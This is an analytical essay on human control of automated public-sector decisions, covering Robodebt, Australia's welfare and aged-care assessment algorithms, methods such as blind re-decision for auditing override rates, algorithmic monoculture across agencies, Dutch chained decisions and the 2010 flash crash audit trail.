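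Carney's tribunal appointment ended in September 2017, and in 2018 he published an article attacking the scheme. The inquiry heard evidence about the timing but found too little evidence to infer that anyone had ended his appointment to avoid scrutiny. His article and another tribunal decision led officials to seek outside legal advice. The lawyers advised in an August 2018 draft that averaging was not permitted, but officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

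In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave similar advice. In November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. It ended the scheme in June 2020, and agreed to cancel the debts based on averaging and repay the money it had collected.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme was flawed from the start, broke social security law and often produced wrong results. In a passage reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes also described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She named the tribunal and the Ombudsman among the checks that had failed to hinder it.

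### How one ruling can change a system

Robodebt is also evidence for the opposite view, because individual cases helped to end it. In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, supported two women who challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the court with nothing to decide. In Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded that November that her averaged debt was not valid.

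Amato's legal argument was much like Carney's, but she made it in open court, with lawyers who had chosen the case for its wider importance. Supporters of test litigation can fairly say that Robodebt lasted so long because nobody brought such a case sooner. But such a case needs a claimant with legal help who will keep going even if the agency offers to cancel her debt, and most people in that position would reasonably accept the offer.

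In *Goldberg*, a dispute over welfare payments in New York led to a published, binding ruling that changed procedures across the United States. Ames and colleagues describe how it imposed a judicial model on much of the administrative state. They also find that agencies have struggled to make mass adjudication adequately accurate, despite the right to a hearing. A court can change a rule for everyone more easily than it can improve the quality of millions of separate decisions.

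Claimants can also combine their cases, so that one settlement does not end the dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, summarised guidelines for agencies that want to hear similar claims together. This option depends on the rules about who may join. American veterans largely lost the ability to use class actions on appeal in 2022, when a federal court restricted who could join them.

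Whether one ruling helps other people therefore depends on publication, escalation and a duty to apply the ruling to similar cases. Publication lets later claimants cite the ruling. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-instance social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or affect policy. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, must now publish decisions that its president considers significant on either ground.

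That duty works well for a fault such as averaging, which a tribunal member can describe as an error of law. It would not help much with double-counted holiday pay, because a member who corrects one claimant's earnings has not reached a significant legal conclusion. It also would not reveal unequal odds like those in Miami, because that would require figures on each decision-maker's results.

Escalation means someone takes the ruling to a person who can change the programme. The Royal Commission recommended that Centrelink's parent agency find important tribunal cases and bring them to senior officials. The new tribunal's president must also inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems. The president can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose hearing the agency must attend. The president cannot refer a finished case unless one of the parties applies, so the department could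 still have declined to apply after Carney's ruling. But the president could have referred the next case about averaging.

Complaints can reach powerful people outside the agency and still be treated as individual matters. Members of the US Congress ask agencies about particular people's claims, a practice that Krass and his co-authors call "congressional intervention". A legislator who receives forty similar complaints could ask about the programme as a whole, but only if her staff compare the files.

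The duty to generalise is the hardest to secure. Australian law already required the department's head to have due regard to tribunal decisions, but this had no effect when nobody passed the decisions on. Members of the new tribunal must consider the senior panel's guidance in similar cases, though it does not bind them as a court's ruling would. Kyrou, president of the old tribunal shortly before it closed, is confident that the reforms would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by settling, but says the president could still have alerted ministers and asked an advisory council to investigate.

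These reforms mostly concern future decisions, but people who have already lost money need the agency to reopen old ones. At the fictional benefits agency, a full duty to generalise would require officials to search the payroll data, after the first successful appeal over holiday pay, for every other claim with the same duplicate entry. They could probably finish the search before the tribunal heard the remaining 149 appeals.

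## Measuring how much people still decide within one programme

An auditor with access to the agency's records can find out how often caseworkers correct the software before the agency sends a decision. Appeals and donated letters do not show this. The obvious figure to ask for is the override rate, the share of automated outputs that a human decision-maker replaces.

### Two explanations for one override rate

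Suppose 10% of the fictional agency's 100,000 automated outputs are wrong, and caseworkers catch 60% of those errors. They override 6,000 outputs, or 6% of the total. Two years later, the override rate is 2%. The supplier may have improved the software, so that only 3.3% of outputs are wrong and caseworkers still catch 60% of the errors. Alternatively, the software may be no better, and caseworkers with less time or confidence may now catch only 20% of its errors.

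| | Wrong outputs | Share caught | Overrides | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Later, if the software improved | 3,333 | 60% | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| Later, if checking got worse | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The number of wrong decisions that reach claimants has either fallen by two-thirds or doubled, and the override rate is the same in both cases. In general:

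$$o = ec + (1-e)f$$

Here $o$ is the override rate, $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong outputs that caseworkers override, and $f$ is the share of correct outputs that they override. The table assumes that $f$ is zero, that caseworkers see every output, that each claim has one right answer, and that every override supplies that answer. Even with these assumptions, an auditor who knows only $o$ cannot work out both $e$ and $c$.

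Without them, the override rate is even harder to interpret. If 10% of outputs were wrong and caseworkers caught none of them but overrode 2.2% of the correct ones, the rate would again be 2%, even though every override made a decision worse.

### Deciding 500 cases again

Blind re-decision can separate these possibilities by having a person decide a sampled case afresh, without seeing the automated output. The auditor draws 500 outputs at random, including some that caseworkers overrode. She removes the software's result and the caseworker's decision from each file, then asks experienced officials to decide the claims.

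She should find about 17 errors if 3.3% of outputs are wrong and about 50 if 10% are. Allowing for chance, the count would usually fall between 9 and 25 in the first case and between 37 and 63 in the second, so she is unlikely to confuse them. With only 100 cases, the two ranges would overlap.

She can use the same files to estimate a rough catch rate, the share of errors that caseworkers correct. At an override rate of 2%, about 10 of the 500 cases will contain an override, and she can check whether caseworkers corrected 10 of 17 errors or 10 of 50.

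This assumes that the officials who decide the cases again are always right. Suppose instead that they make a mistake in 5% of cases, whatever the software did. They would then disagree with the software in about 40 cases if its error rate was 3.3%, and in about 70 if it was 10%. An auditor who took every disagreement for a software error would conclude that the better software was wrong 8% of the time. She can correct for this by giving each file to two officials who do not confer. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about 9.5% of cases, and she can work out from this that each is wrong 5% of the time.

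Mistakes that officials share with the software are more dangerous. If the agency's record counts holiday pay twice, an official who relies on it will refuse the claim just as the software did. Officials also need the claimant's payslip to find that mistake.

Deciding 500 cases at two hours each would take one official seven or eight months, which isn't much for a programme of this size. If the agency can't find anyone able to decide them without the software, the auditor will have evidence of weak human control before counting any errors.

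### Other figures and what they miss

The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that an internal reviewer, tribunal or court changes. It depends on who asks for a review, and a tribunal's rate can fall because the agency settles the strongest challenges before a hearing. It also depends on the reviewer's powers. A reviewer who may correct the recorded facts but must then rerun the same software cannot reverse a decision on the ground that its rule is bad.

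Time per case seems a more direct measure, but it can mislead. A caseworker who spends ninety seconds on a claim can hardly have weighed it, but an average of 12 minutes could mean one minute on half the claims and 23 on the rest. That split might be a sensible division between easy and hard claims, or caseworkers might be approving half of them unread. A caseworker may also spend an hour typing answers into the software without deciding anything.

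An auditor therefore has to ask who may override the software and whether they can do so in practice. A statute may allow an override that the software has no button for, or a manager may discourage staff from using it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a short report that followed one man's complaint, urges agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. Willingness is hard to measure, but an auditor can ask what happened to the last ten caseworkers who overrode a refusal.

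The auditor can find out who controls the rules by picking a threshold in the software and asking who chose it, under what legal power, and how quickly that person could change it. If only the supplier can answer, the agency has less control than it appears to have on its organisation chart.

The last test is whether the agency could run without the system. The best way to check is to switch the software off for a week in one office and count how many claims its staff decide, since a written plan proves little. Being able to stop the software is separate from being able to work without it, and stopping is much easier where claimants keep their money in the meantime.

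### A decision that nobody made

An Australian case shows why the auditor must look at both the law and the software. Job seekers there have to meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and looking for work, to receive income support. A mostly automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises people who fail to meet them. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody added a step for that decision to the software.

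According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, officials still decided whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If they decided she had none, the software cancelled her payment. She could truthfully have been told that a person had looked at her case. A count of human involvement would also have included it, even though no official had made the most important decision, which was whether to cancel her payment.

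Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the agencies' quality checks did not find them. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the employment department on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. It did not pause cancellations under another section of the law until September 2024, after they had affected 45 people.

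The department had itself developed the change in the law but did not carry it into its policies and processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's August 2025 investigation report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examines why. According to iTnews, one reason was a mistaken assumption that the officials who drafted the law also knew how the software worked. Another was that the government had not intended the new law to require changes to its systems.

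Blind re-decision could have missed this fault in two ways. Officials working from the department's out-of-date policies would have left out the same step as the software, so they would have needed to consult the statute. Cancellations also averaged only about 35 a month, so a sample of 500 from all welfare decisions might have contained none. The auditor would have had to sample cancellations separately.

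The department later released an independent review of the system. Austaxpolicy's *Final report Targeted Compliance Framework assurance review* describes the review as examining whether the software's rules could be traced back to law and policy. This is a good way to find rules with no legal basis, but the 2022 fault was a legal requirement with no matching rule. To find faults like that, an auditor also has to start with the statute and look for each of its steps in the software.

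The agencies accepted the Ombudsman's seven recommendations, which included annual training in administrative law and active searches for automation errors. A second report followed in December 2025. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations addressed to it. By then another Australian department had begun using a tool whose results officials had no legal power to change.

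### The Integrated Assessment Tool

When an older Australian applies for public funding for care at home, an assessor interviews her and enters her answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm uses the answers to set her funding level under the Support at Home programme, and another sets her priority in the queue. *Aged care single assessment system*, a summary from Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. If outsiders can't understand it, that is probably because they haven't seen the rules, not because a machine-learning model is too complex to explain.

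The programme has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an April 2026 Hindustan Times commentary by the health policy researcher Hal Swerissen. He says the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, find out what care they need, and check whether the care they receive leads to good results. There was no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had estimated from a person's answers how much support she would need.

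Swerissen also points out that the tool combines 11 tests, each with its own error rate. If each test independently went wrong for 3% of people, at least one would go wrong for 28% of them. Fewer people would get the wrong funding level, because a small error in one test may not push the total across a threshold. But the way errors add up across tests is a reason to check the final result as well as the individual tests.

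Assessors could override the tool until Support at Home began in November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. Swerissen says the decision went against expert advice, and that Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, felt "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm.

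The assessor still collects the information. She also helps to prepare a support plan and approves some services, as Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* explains, but only within the limits that the software has set. Because a professional interviews every applicant, measuring time per case would make it look as though people made the decisions in this programme. The override rate would be zero however well or badly the algorithm worked.

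A serious argument for the change is that human assessors disagree with one another, and a funding level that depends on which assessor visits is unfair in much the same way as the odds in American asylum courts. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said A$4 billion had been wrongly allocated under the previous system. The article accepts that this may be true but argues that correcting allocation errors does not give older people a system they can understand and contest. The old errors arguably also justify a better method of assessment, but they would justify a ban on overrides only if overrides had caused them.

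People may still have control despite the ban. Ministers chose the ban and the department sets the rules, so control may only have moved from assessors to officials in Canberra. Whether those officials really exercise it depends on whether they understand the rules and check the results.

An assessor who cannot override the tool may also influence the result in another way. If she knows which answers lead to more funding, she may be tempted to enter them for someone she thinks the tool will treat badly. Nobody would record this as an override, and the false answers would make the department's data on people's needs less accurate. There is no evidence here of how often this happens, but an auditor could look for it by having a second assessor repeat some interviews.

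### Complaints about a tool, or the tool itself

By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally requested a review of their assessment. This figure doesn't include outcomes, so it can't be used to calculate a reversal rate. If assessors were completing about 200,000 assessments a year, as they had in 2024–25, roughly 1% of assessments since November had led to a request. So few requests might mean that most people were satisfied, or that they didn't know how the tool had reached its result and saw no grounds to object. Swerissen describes the review process as potentially cumbersome and stressful, and says that requests for help to the Older Persons Advocacy Network rose by 50% in the three months he considers.

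In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating complaints about the assessments. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that he was not directly investigating the algorithm, a distinction that critics considered almost absurd. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, asked him to examine the algorithm too in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described it as an investigation into the use of the tool.

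The critics had a point, because an investigator could find that staff had handled every complaint politely and on time even if the tool had underfunded everyone who complained. But complaints can lead to a wider inquiry. According to an internal manual, Commonwealth Ombudsman investigators can open one on their own initiative when they see a trend in complaints, and even a single complaint can point to a systemic problem. The investigation eventually went well beyond individual complaints, but it never examined the charity's main concern, whether the algorithm gave people the right level of care.

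The dispute had meanwhile moved to parliament, where the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill in June. The bill was meant to let assessors overrule the tool (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule*, 2026). HelloCare (2026) later explained that it would also have required assessment notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. The bill would thus have improved individual explanations and given assessors a power that explanations alone do not provide.

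The Senate passed it over the government's opposition. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae then promised the government would devise its own form of human oversight.

### The Ombudsman's findings

Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. It covered the legislation, the public information about the tool, the department's trials and consultations, and its supervision of the organisations that carry out assessments. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

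EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the legal finding that assessors have no authority to replace the tool's decisions, even when they judge the result clinically inappropriate. The public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. One was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to seek review, and let outsiders examine the rules and algorithms involved. The other was that the government should give some body the job of checking how agencies automate decisions.

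The department's supervision was weak as well. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, says the department did not make sure that assessment providers met the quality-control requirements in their contracts, or check whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. According to Socialmag, the department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

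According to Orange City Life, Anderson said the department had failed to understand "key components" of its own legal framework and might still not understand them. This weakens the argument that control had merely moved to Canberra, because officials who write a rule without understanding its legal effect have little control over the programme, even though they have authority over it.

He also said that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". That is a judgement about the available evidence. The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that many outcomes were inappropriate, but the investigation gives no error rate to support that claim.

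The department defended its testing by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even without that objection, a trial of the questions could show only that assessors were able to ask them and record consistent answers, not whether the algorithm gave people with those answers enough money for their care.

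The 200,000 assessments could be more useful than the department's defence suggests. If the department recorded the level of care that assessors thought each person needed, it could run the same answers through the current algorithm and compare the results. This would take little work, but it would be a weaker test than having assessors decide the cases again without seeing the tool's recommendation, because the recommendation might have influenced their original judgements.

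Another part of the defence was that funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. But a tool that placed everyone on the lowest level would also be consistent. The department would have to show that people with similar needs receive similar funding, which requires a measure of need that does not come from the tool.

The report made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the officials responsible for assessments could substitute their own decision for a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in an older person's best interests. Others included a full review of the legislation and the algorithm's rules, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits. An independent clinical evaluation would cover what his own investigation had not.

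### The response

The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides, which does not commit it to act. It pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases, which the government had promised in July and announced on 16 October. The procedure lets assessors refer a result to the department if they think it is wrong. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

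Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. That will depend more on how many cases the referral route handles than on how the procedure is worded. If 5% of 200,000 assessments a year were wrong, 10,000 people would get the wrong result, and a route that handled 500 cases could help at most one in twenty of them. A low number of changed results would also be hard to interpret, because officials might describe the route as exceptional and then cite its rare use as evidence that the tool works. An auditor would need to know how many cases assessors referred, how many the department refused to consider, and how many wrong results nobody referred.

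The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. That is a good test of published information about a rules-based system, because an expert with all the rules and a person's answers should get exactly the same funding level as the tool.

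The government also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and said it would publish the report in the first half of 2027. Ruston accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt. But Robodebt raised debts by a method that had no legal basis, whereas aged care legislation prevents assessors from replacing the tool's decisions. An applicant who wants a human to decide therefore needs parliament to change the law, and may get little help from a tribunal.

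In November, the Senate committee examining Support at Home released an interim report. The committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). This was one of 19 recommendations, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story. The committee wanted the law changed immediately to allow human intervention during assessment, which would spare applicants from having to request a review later. Labor senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

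Senators also argued that the tools often underestimate people's needs. They may be right, and Swerissen had warned that this could happen. But the Ombudsman's investigation can't show whether the tools do this, and complaints, like appeals, don't reveal errors in people's favour.

### What an applicant could have discovered

A single applicant could have learned her funding level, her priority and roughly how long she would wait. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months despite considerable needs. An applicant could also have learned from her assessor that the result looked wrong and that the assessor was not allowed to change it. The same law applied to every assessor, so she could discover this programme-wide restriction from one case.

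She could even have asked her assessor about his clinical qualifications. But she could not have known that the department had failed to check whether all the other assessors were qualified, that it had not enforced quality control in its contracts, or that the trials it cited were of earlier versions of the tool. The Ombudsman had to investigate the department to establish those facts. The history of the override came out when senators questioned officials at a public hearing.

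Nobody had yet established whether the algorithm gave people the right funding. The independent review could find out by having clinicians reassess 500 randomly chosen applicants without seeing the tool's result. Because there are eight funding levels, a difference of one level might reflect reasonable disagreement, so two clinicians should assess each person separately. If they usually agreed with each other and mostly chose a higher level when they differed from the tool, the senators would have strong evidence of underfunding. If the clinicians disagreed with each other as often as they disagreed with the tool, the department would have a better argument for consistency than any it has offered so far.

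## Tracing how automated systems affect one another

Deciding 500 cases again can show how well one programme works, but people who need one kind of public help often apply for others too. Suppose three agencies, for benefits, housing and childcare, each decide on the same 100,000 people and each refuse 20% of them. If the refusals are independent, so that a refusal from one agency makes a refusal from another neither more nor less likely, the number of people who get nothing from any agency is:

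$$100{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 800$$

If all three agencies use the same score and the same pass mark, they refuse the same 20,000 people.

| Agencies that refuse a person | People, if refusals are independent | People, if all use the same score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51,200 | 80,000 |
| One | 38,400 | 0 |
| Two | 9,600 | 0 |
| All three | 800 | 20,000 |

Someone refused by all three agencies will read the same three letters whether the refusals are independent or come from a shared score, and all three letters may be true. The agencies' statistics won't help her either, because each agency reports 20,000 refusals either way. An auditor can tell the difference only by following the same people through all three programmes, but a small sample is enough. Among 100 people drawn at random, the auditor should find about one whom every agency refused if the refusals are independent,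 and about 20 if the agencies share a score.

A large overlap can occur even when nothing is wrong. Suppose 10,000 of these people earn too much for any of the three programmes, and each agency independently refuses 10,000 of the other 90,000. About 10,100 people would then get three refusals, nearly all for a good reason, even though the agencies share no software. The shared score also leaves far more people with no refusal. Whether the score is harmful depends on how often it is wrong and which people it is wrong about.

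### When many agencies rely on one algorithm

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. It already exists in government. The paper reports that in May 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one company, HireVue.

People had worried that a shared algorithm might fail everywhere at once or keep rejecting the same individuals. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can also lower the average quality of decisions when nothing unexpected happens, even if it is more accurate case by case than the methods it replaces. They studied hiring, where a good candidate whom the algorithm undervalues gets no second chance with an employer who would have judged her differently.

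A simpler, hypothetical example shows how this can happen in welfare. A group of 1,000 families is entitled to help from all three agencies. Caseworkers at each agency wrongly refuse 15% of them, and mistakes at one agency are independent of mistakes at the others. The agencies then adopt shared software that wrongly refuses only 10%. Each agency now makes 100 mistakes instead of 150, so its managers can report an improvement. But the number of families who get no help from any agency rises from about 3 to 100, because the software refuses the same families at all three.

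Kleinberg and Raghavan do not claim that monoculture is always harmful, and recent work suggests the harm may be limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can be an "ensemble", which combines the judgements of many algorithms. In its comparisons, a shared ensemble chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse. It also argues that when firms choose rationally whether to adopt a common technology, having that option can do only modest harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

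These results are less reassuring for benefits. When an employer overlooks a good candidate, someone else gets the job, so the total loss may be small. Nobody gains in the same way when an agency wrongly refuses a family, and the family doesn't choose which technology the agency adopts. An ensemble would only partly help. If all three agencies followed a majority vote among three independent caseworkers, they would wrongly refuse about 61 of the 1,000 families, and all 61 would get nothing. Separate assessments, however, give people with no entitlement three chances of a mistaken payment.

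Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is of moral concern only in special circumstances, such as when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, are used in many places. An arbitrary judgement can then exclude one person from many opportunities. This can happen even if error rates are equal for men and women, because the algorithm could still misjudge the same individuals every time. Their argument may apply even more widely in government, where a claimant cannot apply elsewhere and a single arbitrary refusal can leave her with nothing.

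### What studies of real systems have found

Outcome homogenisation is the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as a model or training data, will produce more of it. Its tests on foundation models, which developers adapt to many different tasks, gave mixed results. An auditor can measure homogenisation by comparing the observed overlap with the overlap that independence would produce:

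$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every agency refuses}}{r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the refusal rates of the $k$ agencies. $H$ is 1 if the three agencies decide independently and 25 if they share a score. It is about 13 in the example of the 10,000 high earners, where the agencies share only a sensible income limit.

In the largest study of real decisions, Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million job applications made between December 2018 and December 2022. Software from the company pymetrics screened the applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, and a model for the position scored the results. On average, the software declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

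Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Total rejection was also more common than independence predicted, for every number of applications, in a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate.

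Some of this happened because 42 models scored applicants for more than one company, so anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score from both. Few people applied to companies that shared a model, though. A more common cause was probably that different models used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. Playing badly once could therefore affect every application pymetrics scored in that period.

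Some applicants may also have suited the jobs less well, in which case careful human recruiters might have rejected them everywhere too. Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if each company decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing to each employer, so there were few weak candidates for recruiters to agree on rejecting. The comparison cannot show how often separate recruiters would have rejected the same real people.

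Their simulation offers auditors a more useful method. The models always give the same score for the same data, so pymetrics could run applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for. It did this for 939 people and 495 models, and even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. When the researchers assumed that people applied more widely than they really had, but not to every job, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. A government auditor could run one sample of claims through several agencies' software in the same way if each agency let her use a copy.

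The study also found that a supplier's overall figures can hide problems at particular customers. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes the 80% rule of thumb. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. A supplier that serves forty benefit offices could likewise publish an acceptable average for all of them even if some offices had problems.

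Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem either. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups and colleagues studied the results people get from all the systems in a setting, instead of testing one system at a time. They found homogeneous outcomes in several settings, and improving the models mostly did not reduce them. When they compared medical systems with two dermatologists, the dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted how the systems performed as a group. Some cases may therefore be hard for anyone, although shared training data or methods could also explain why systems fail together.

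*ClinEdge* (2026) found something similar in newer systems. It tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult medical cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong answer. For example, six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who needed conservative care. The cases were deliberately unusual, so they do not show how often the systems would agree on ordinary ones. But an agency would most want a second opinion on unusual cases, and it should check that a second system makes different mistakes before paying for one.

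### Decisions built on other decisions

Agencies can also affect one another without sharing software. A chained decision takes another body's automated output as its input. Suppose the city housing office charges full rent to anyone whom the benefits agency has refused. The benefits agency counts a claimant's holiday pay twice, so she loses her benefit and her rent rises by €150 a month. The housing office explains, correctly, that the benefits agency refused her. If she wins her benefit appeal six months later, she will have overpaid €900 in rent, and the housing office won't refund it unless somebody tells it about the appeal.

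van Eck (2019), in *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection*, studied real chains in the Netherlands. One began when parents registered a birth with their municipality, which passed their data to the agency responsible for child benefit. Software handled 77% of applications for child benefit without human involvement. Another agency, part of the tax administration, then used the result to decide on a supplement called child budget. Since child benefit was the first condition for the supplement, a refusal from one agency led to a refusal from the other.

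The tax administration similarly set an official income figure for each person and stored it in a national database, and the law required other agencies to use this figure for certain decisions. Someone who did not have to file a tax return received no formal decision about the figure and could challenge it only when another agency relied on it.

Van Eck identified two weaknesses. First, nobody outside the agencies could examine the software's decision rules, so neither a citizen nor a judge could fully check a decision. Second, the effects of a decision spread to other agencies. A parent who objected usually reached a human official, but the objection might not undo everything that other agencies had already done. When a court annuls a decision, the law treats it as if it had never existed, but the next agency cannot easily do the same in its computer systems. Van Eck found that agencies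 could be reluctant to revise past decisions for fear of unforeseen effects in those systems. The first agency did not consider the later consequences its responsibility.

In August 2018, the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, described the same problem through the case of a woman called Esther (Raad van State, 2018). Her municipality had removed her from the population register because she spent part of each year abroad. Her new status was "departed, destination unknown". The chamber of commerce automatically deregistered her business, she stopped building up a state pension, and she lost her health insurance. Each body could have given her an accurate reason based on the register. But no one could explain why she had lost all these things at once, because no one had considered whether travelling a lot should have that result.

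In Esther's case, the register may not even have contained a mistake, because data that is right for one purpose can be wrong for another. The child benefit agency usually took addresses from the population register, although child benefit law defined residence differently. Different schemes also defined "income" differently. A claimant could check that every agency held the correct figure and still not discover that one agency should have used a different figure.

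Errors in the data can take years to correct. After a man called Harold reported his driving licence stolen, other people used it to register 140 cars in his name. He spent 18 days in detention over the resulting fines and lost his job, and the vehicle authority took 16 years to remove the cars from his name.

The Council recommended that each decision explain which automated rules the agency used and which data or decisions it took from other bodies. It also wanted a person to reconsider automated decisions when citizens objected, and agencies to investigate whether an objection pointed to a wider problem. These explanations would help Esther trace her lost insurance back to the municipality, but they would not help the municipality find out what else would follow from removing her. Article 19 of the GDPR partly addresses this by requiring a body that corrects personal data to tell everyone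 it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The Council noted that the government still had to work out how to do this effectively.

It was sceptical of a supervisor with powers over a whole chain, because this would complicate responsibilities without necessarily helping the person affected. That objection is reasonable against a supervisor who can overturn decisions, but weaker against an auditor who can only look across agencies, since she would not have to take over anyone's powers. The responsible state secretary, Knops (2018), had told parliament in March that the government certainly did not intend citizens to suffer from its use of computers, but Esther's loss of insurance did not require anyone to intend it.

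### An audit trail for financial markets

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a leading index of US share prices, fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering. Financial regulators then had to investigate a failure across many operators. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, about 250 firms traded one important futures contract in the hour under investigation.

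Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, wrote in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" for the market disruption. Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences between markets moved elsewhere, and the disruption spread widely within minutes.

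According to the lessons from the regulators' joint report, reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), a program that sells without regard to price can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, and such programs can interact with other firms' trading algorithms in ways that quickly drive buyers and sellers away. The selling program may have done exactly what its owner wanted, so even a perfect explanation of it would not have explained the crash. The regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010), but the final report took nearly five months.

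In the same year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders and trades across the country's stock and options markets. Firms must timestamp each event and synchronise their clocks so that investigators can tell which market moved first. The system links the stages of each order, and firms must correct errors in their reports.

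Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* reports that the SEC estimated the trail's annual operating costs at $55.8 million when it approved the plan in 2016. By 2025 they had passed $248 million, mainly because trading and message traffic grew sharply. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on funding the trail. SIFMA, a securities industry association, also complained about privacy, cost overruns and insular decision-making in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

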